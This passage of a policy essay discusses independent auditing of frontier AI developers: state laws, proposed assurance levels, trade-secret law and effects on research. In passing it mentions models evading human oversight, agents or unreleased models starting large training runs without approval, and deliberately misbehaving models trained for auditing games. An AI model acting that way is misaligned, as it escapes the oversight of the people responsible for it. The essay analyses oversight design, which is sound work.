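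Government evaluators have political superiors. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is meant to be independent, had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. A developer might worry that such an office would use what evaluators learned for other purposes, and the public might worry that it would suppress a finding. A private auditor avoids this political pressure but is exposed to pressure from the developer if the developer chooses and pays it.

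### State laws

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of those risks, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so a company can be more open in them than in a published report.

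The state receives a summary of the company's own assessment and has no right to send anyone to check it. A summary could be accurate but uninformative, like the public version of Anthropic's August report.

Like California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on a proposal that would go further by stationing independent auditors inside the leading developers.

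Another Californian bill, SB 27, appeared on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill would limit the share of computing power a company can use for AI research and impose a delay before staff can use a new model for that research. Enforcing the limit would require the kind of compute accounting described in the previous section and would raise the same disputes over which work counts as research. Enforcing the delay would require the state to know when a model was finished and when staff first used it. METR obtained dates of staff access from Anthropic by agreement.

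### Four levels of assurance

A law that says only "independent audit" could mean anything from a week of prompting to a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of AVERI and more than forty co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell these apart. The levels describe how much an audit's conclusions still depend on trusting the company:

| Level | What auditors examine | Dependence on the company | Status in January 2026 |
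|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one AI system, for a limited time | Heavy reliance on information it provides | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well | Less reliance on its statements, and more access to non-public information | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
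| AAL-4 | The same, with continuous verification | Auditors can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

An auditor needs more access at higher levels. This can include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of how the company makes decisions, and interviews with staff. The audit explicitly covers internal use, because a model can cause harm without being released. The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material on the company's premises to only some of the auditors, or having an AI system summarise it.

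METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn had several features of AAL-2, including staff interviews and data on computing power. But METR studied only one question, and Anthropic could decline requests. Although the Gemini pilot protected secrets much better, its auditors learned far less about the company, so it would not rank above AAL-1. AAL-4 would need an independent way to discover models and computers that the company does not mention, which neither exercise had.

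*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes giving the public a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full one. A regulator could then have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Each report would list the conditions under which its conclusions hold and would lapse automatically when those conditions were no longer met. For instance, an audit of internal use might lapse when staff switched to a new model.

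The levels do not replace rules about what companies may do. An auditor can reliably report that agents start training runs without approval, but someone else has to decide whether that is acceptable. The paper says audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against.

### What happens to a secret shown to an auditor

Industry groups have objected that these bills could put trade secrets at risk. When the June draft proposed independent audits, Patrick Hedger of the technology trade group NetChoice said the audits "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

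Showing someone a trade secret does not by itself end its legal protection. American and European law both protect information that is valuable because it is not generally known, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Binding an auditor to confidentiality before showing them training code is such a step, as it is with lawyers and suppliers. Protection ends when the information becomes generally known or the owner gives it to people who are free to repeat it.

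Compulsory disclosure to a government raises a further question, which the US Supreme Court considered in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get permission to sell its pesticides. The law let the agency use those data when it assessed competitors' products and publish some of them. The court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted the data:

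| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the agency broke the promise |
| After September 1978 | Advance notice of how the agency could use and disclose the data | No |

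For an AI law, the case suggests that legislators can demand companies' secrets if they state beforehand who will see them and what will happen to them. But if the government breaks its promise, the company can normally recover only money, which does not make the information secret again.

The comparison with pesticides is weaker for models used only inside a company. Monsanto gave up its data in exchange for permission to sell a product, but a developer that runs a model only for its own staff is not seeking permission to sell anything. American courts have sometimes rejected such an exchange even for products on sale. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies submit ingredient lists that the state could then publish. A law that forced developers to publish their training methods would be open to a similar challenge,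 but one that let an inspector read them in confidence would be much easier to defend because the secret would keep its value.

Government and private auditors also face different confidentiality rules. A US government employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority commits a federal crime punishable by up to a year in prison. An employee of a private verification organisation may be bound only by a contract, unless the law that creates the audits extends the same penalty to them.

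#### Why leaks still cost something

Legal duties are mostly enforced after the damage is done. An auditor might learn that a small change to training halves the computing power it needs, then join a competitor a year later. If the competitor makes the same change, the first company has to discover this and prove that the idea came from the auditor. The competitor's researchers might have found it themselves, and the auditor may honestly not remember where they first heard it.

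*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. An auditor in California probably couldn't impose one by contract, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job. Legislators could instead write the waiting period into the law on audits.

Technical access protects trade secrets well when the secret is the model's weights, because the auditor never holds a copy. It can also protect business plans if the overseer needs only a narrow fact. It protects training methods much less, because an auditor who checks whether training put pressure on a model's chain of thought has to learn how the company trains its models. Protection for those methods comes from a small team, legal penalties and a waiting period, and some risk remains.

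### Freedom to do research

Developers can also object that inspection will slow research or make researchers more cautious. EU legislators accepted part of this argument. The AI Act's preamble says the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development, and for that reason the Act exempts work done before a model reaches the market.

Delay is the easier drawback to estimate. If a company gives its staff 40 new versions of its models in a year, and evaluators need 20 working days for each, testing them one after another would take 800 working days, while a year has about 250. The company would have to leave versions unused for months, or the government would need several teams working in parallel. Researchers often learn what a model is good for by using it, so if testing had to happen before any internal use, nobody might know yet what to test.

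The effect on people's behaviour is harder to measure. Researchers may stop writing down doubts and half-formed ideas if an outsider might read them. *The Transparency Paradox* (Ethan Bernstein, 2012) describes a field experiment in a Chinese mobile phone factory where managers could watch every production line. Workers had been hiding their own improvements from observers. When curtains screened some lines from view, output on those lines rose by as much as 10–15%. AI researchers whose messages an auditor might search are in a very different position from factory workers watched by their own managers, but they could have the same reason to hide useful experiments.

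Safety research could suffer in particular, because some of it, such as auditing games, depends on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If a law punished a company for every misbehaving model in its records, the easiest way to comply would be to stop looking for misbehavior. An overseer could avoid this by exempting declared experiments and by being more lenient about incidents that the company finds and reports than about those it hides.

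Lawmakers can reduce these burdens by choosing what auditors inspect and when. They could require tests only when a model is much more capable than the last one tested, or when staff give it a dangerous permission, such as starting large training runs. If 4 of the 40 versions met either condition, testing them one after another would take 80 working days instead of 800. Researchers could keep using a new model in a restricted environment during the tests. Auditors could read records months after the work, which would interfere less with ongoing experiments but would be too late to prevent an accident.

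Narrow answers help ease employees' fear of being watched. Under the weekly check Rinberg proposed, no outsider would see who wrote what. Staff would still know that a bad answer might bring an investigator, which is meant to deter some conduct, such as letting an unreleased model start a large training run without approval.

Better technology cannot resolve objections to what an overseer might do with an audit's result. Under the SAFE AI Act draft or California's SB 27, a government could respond to an audit by limiting how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power its researchers use. A company that opposes such limits has reason to resist giving even a yes-or-no answer from a perfectly secure enclave, because the government could use that answer as evidence for slowing its research.
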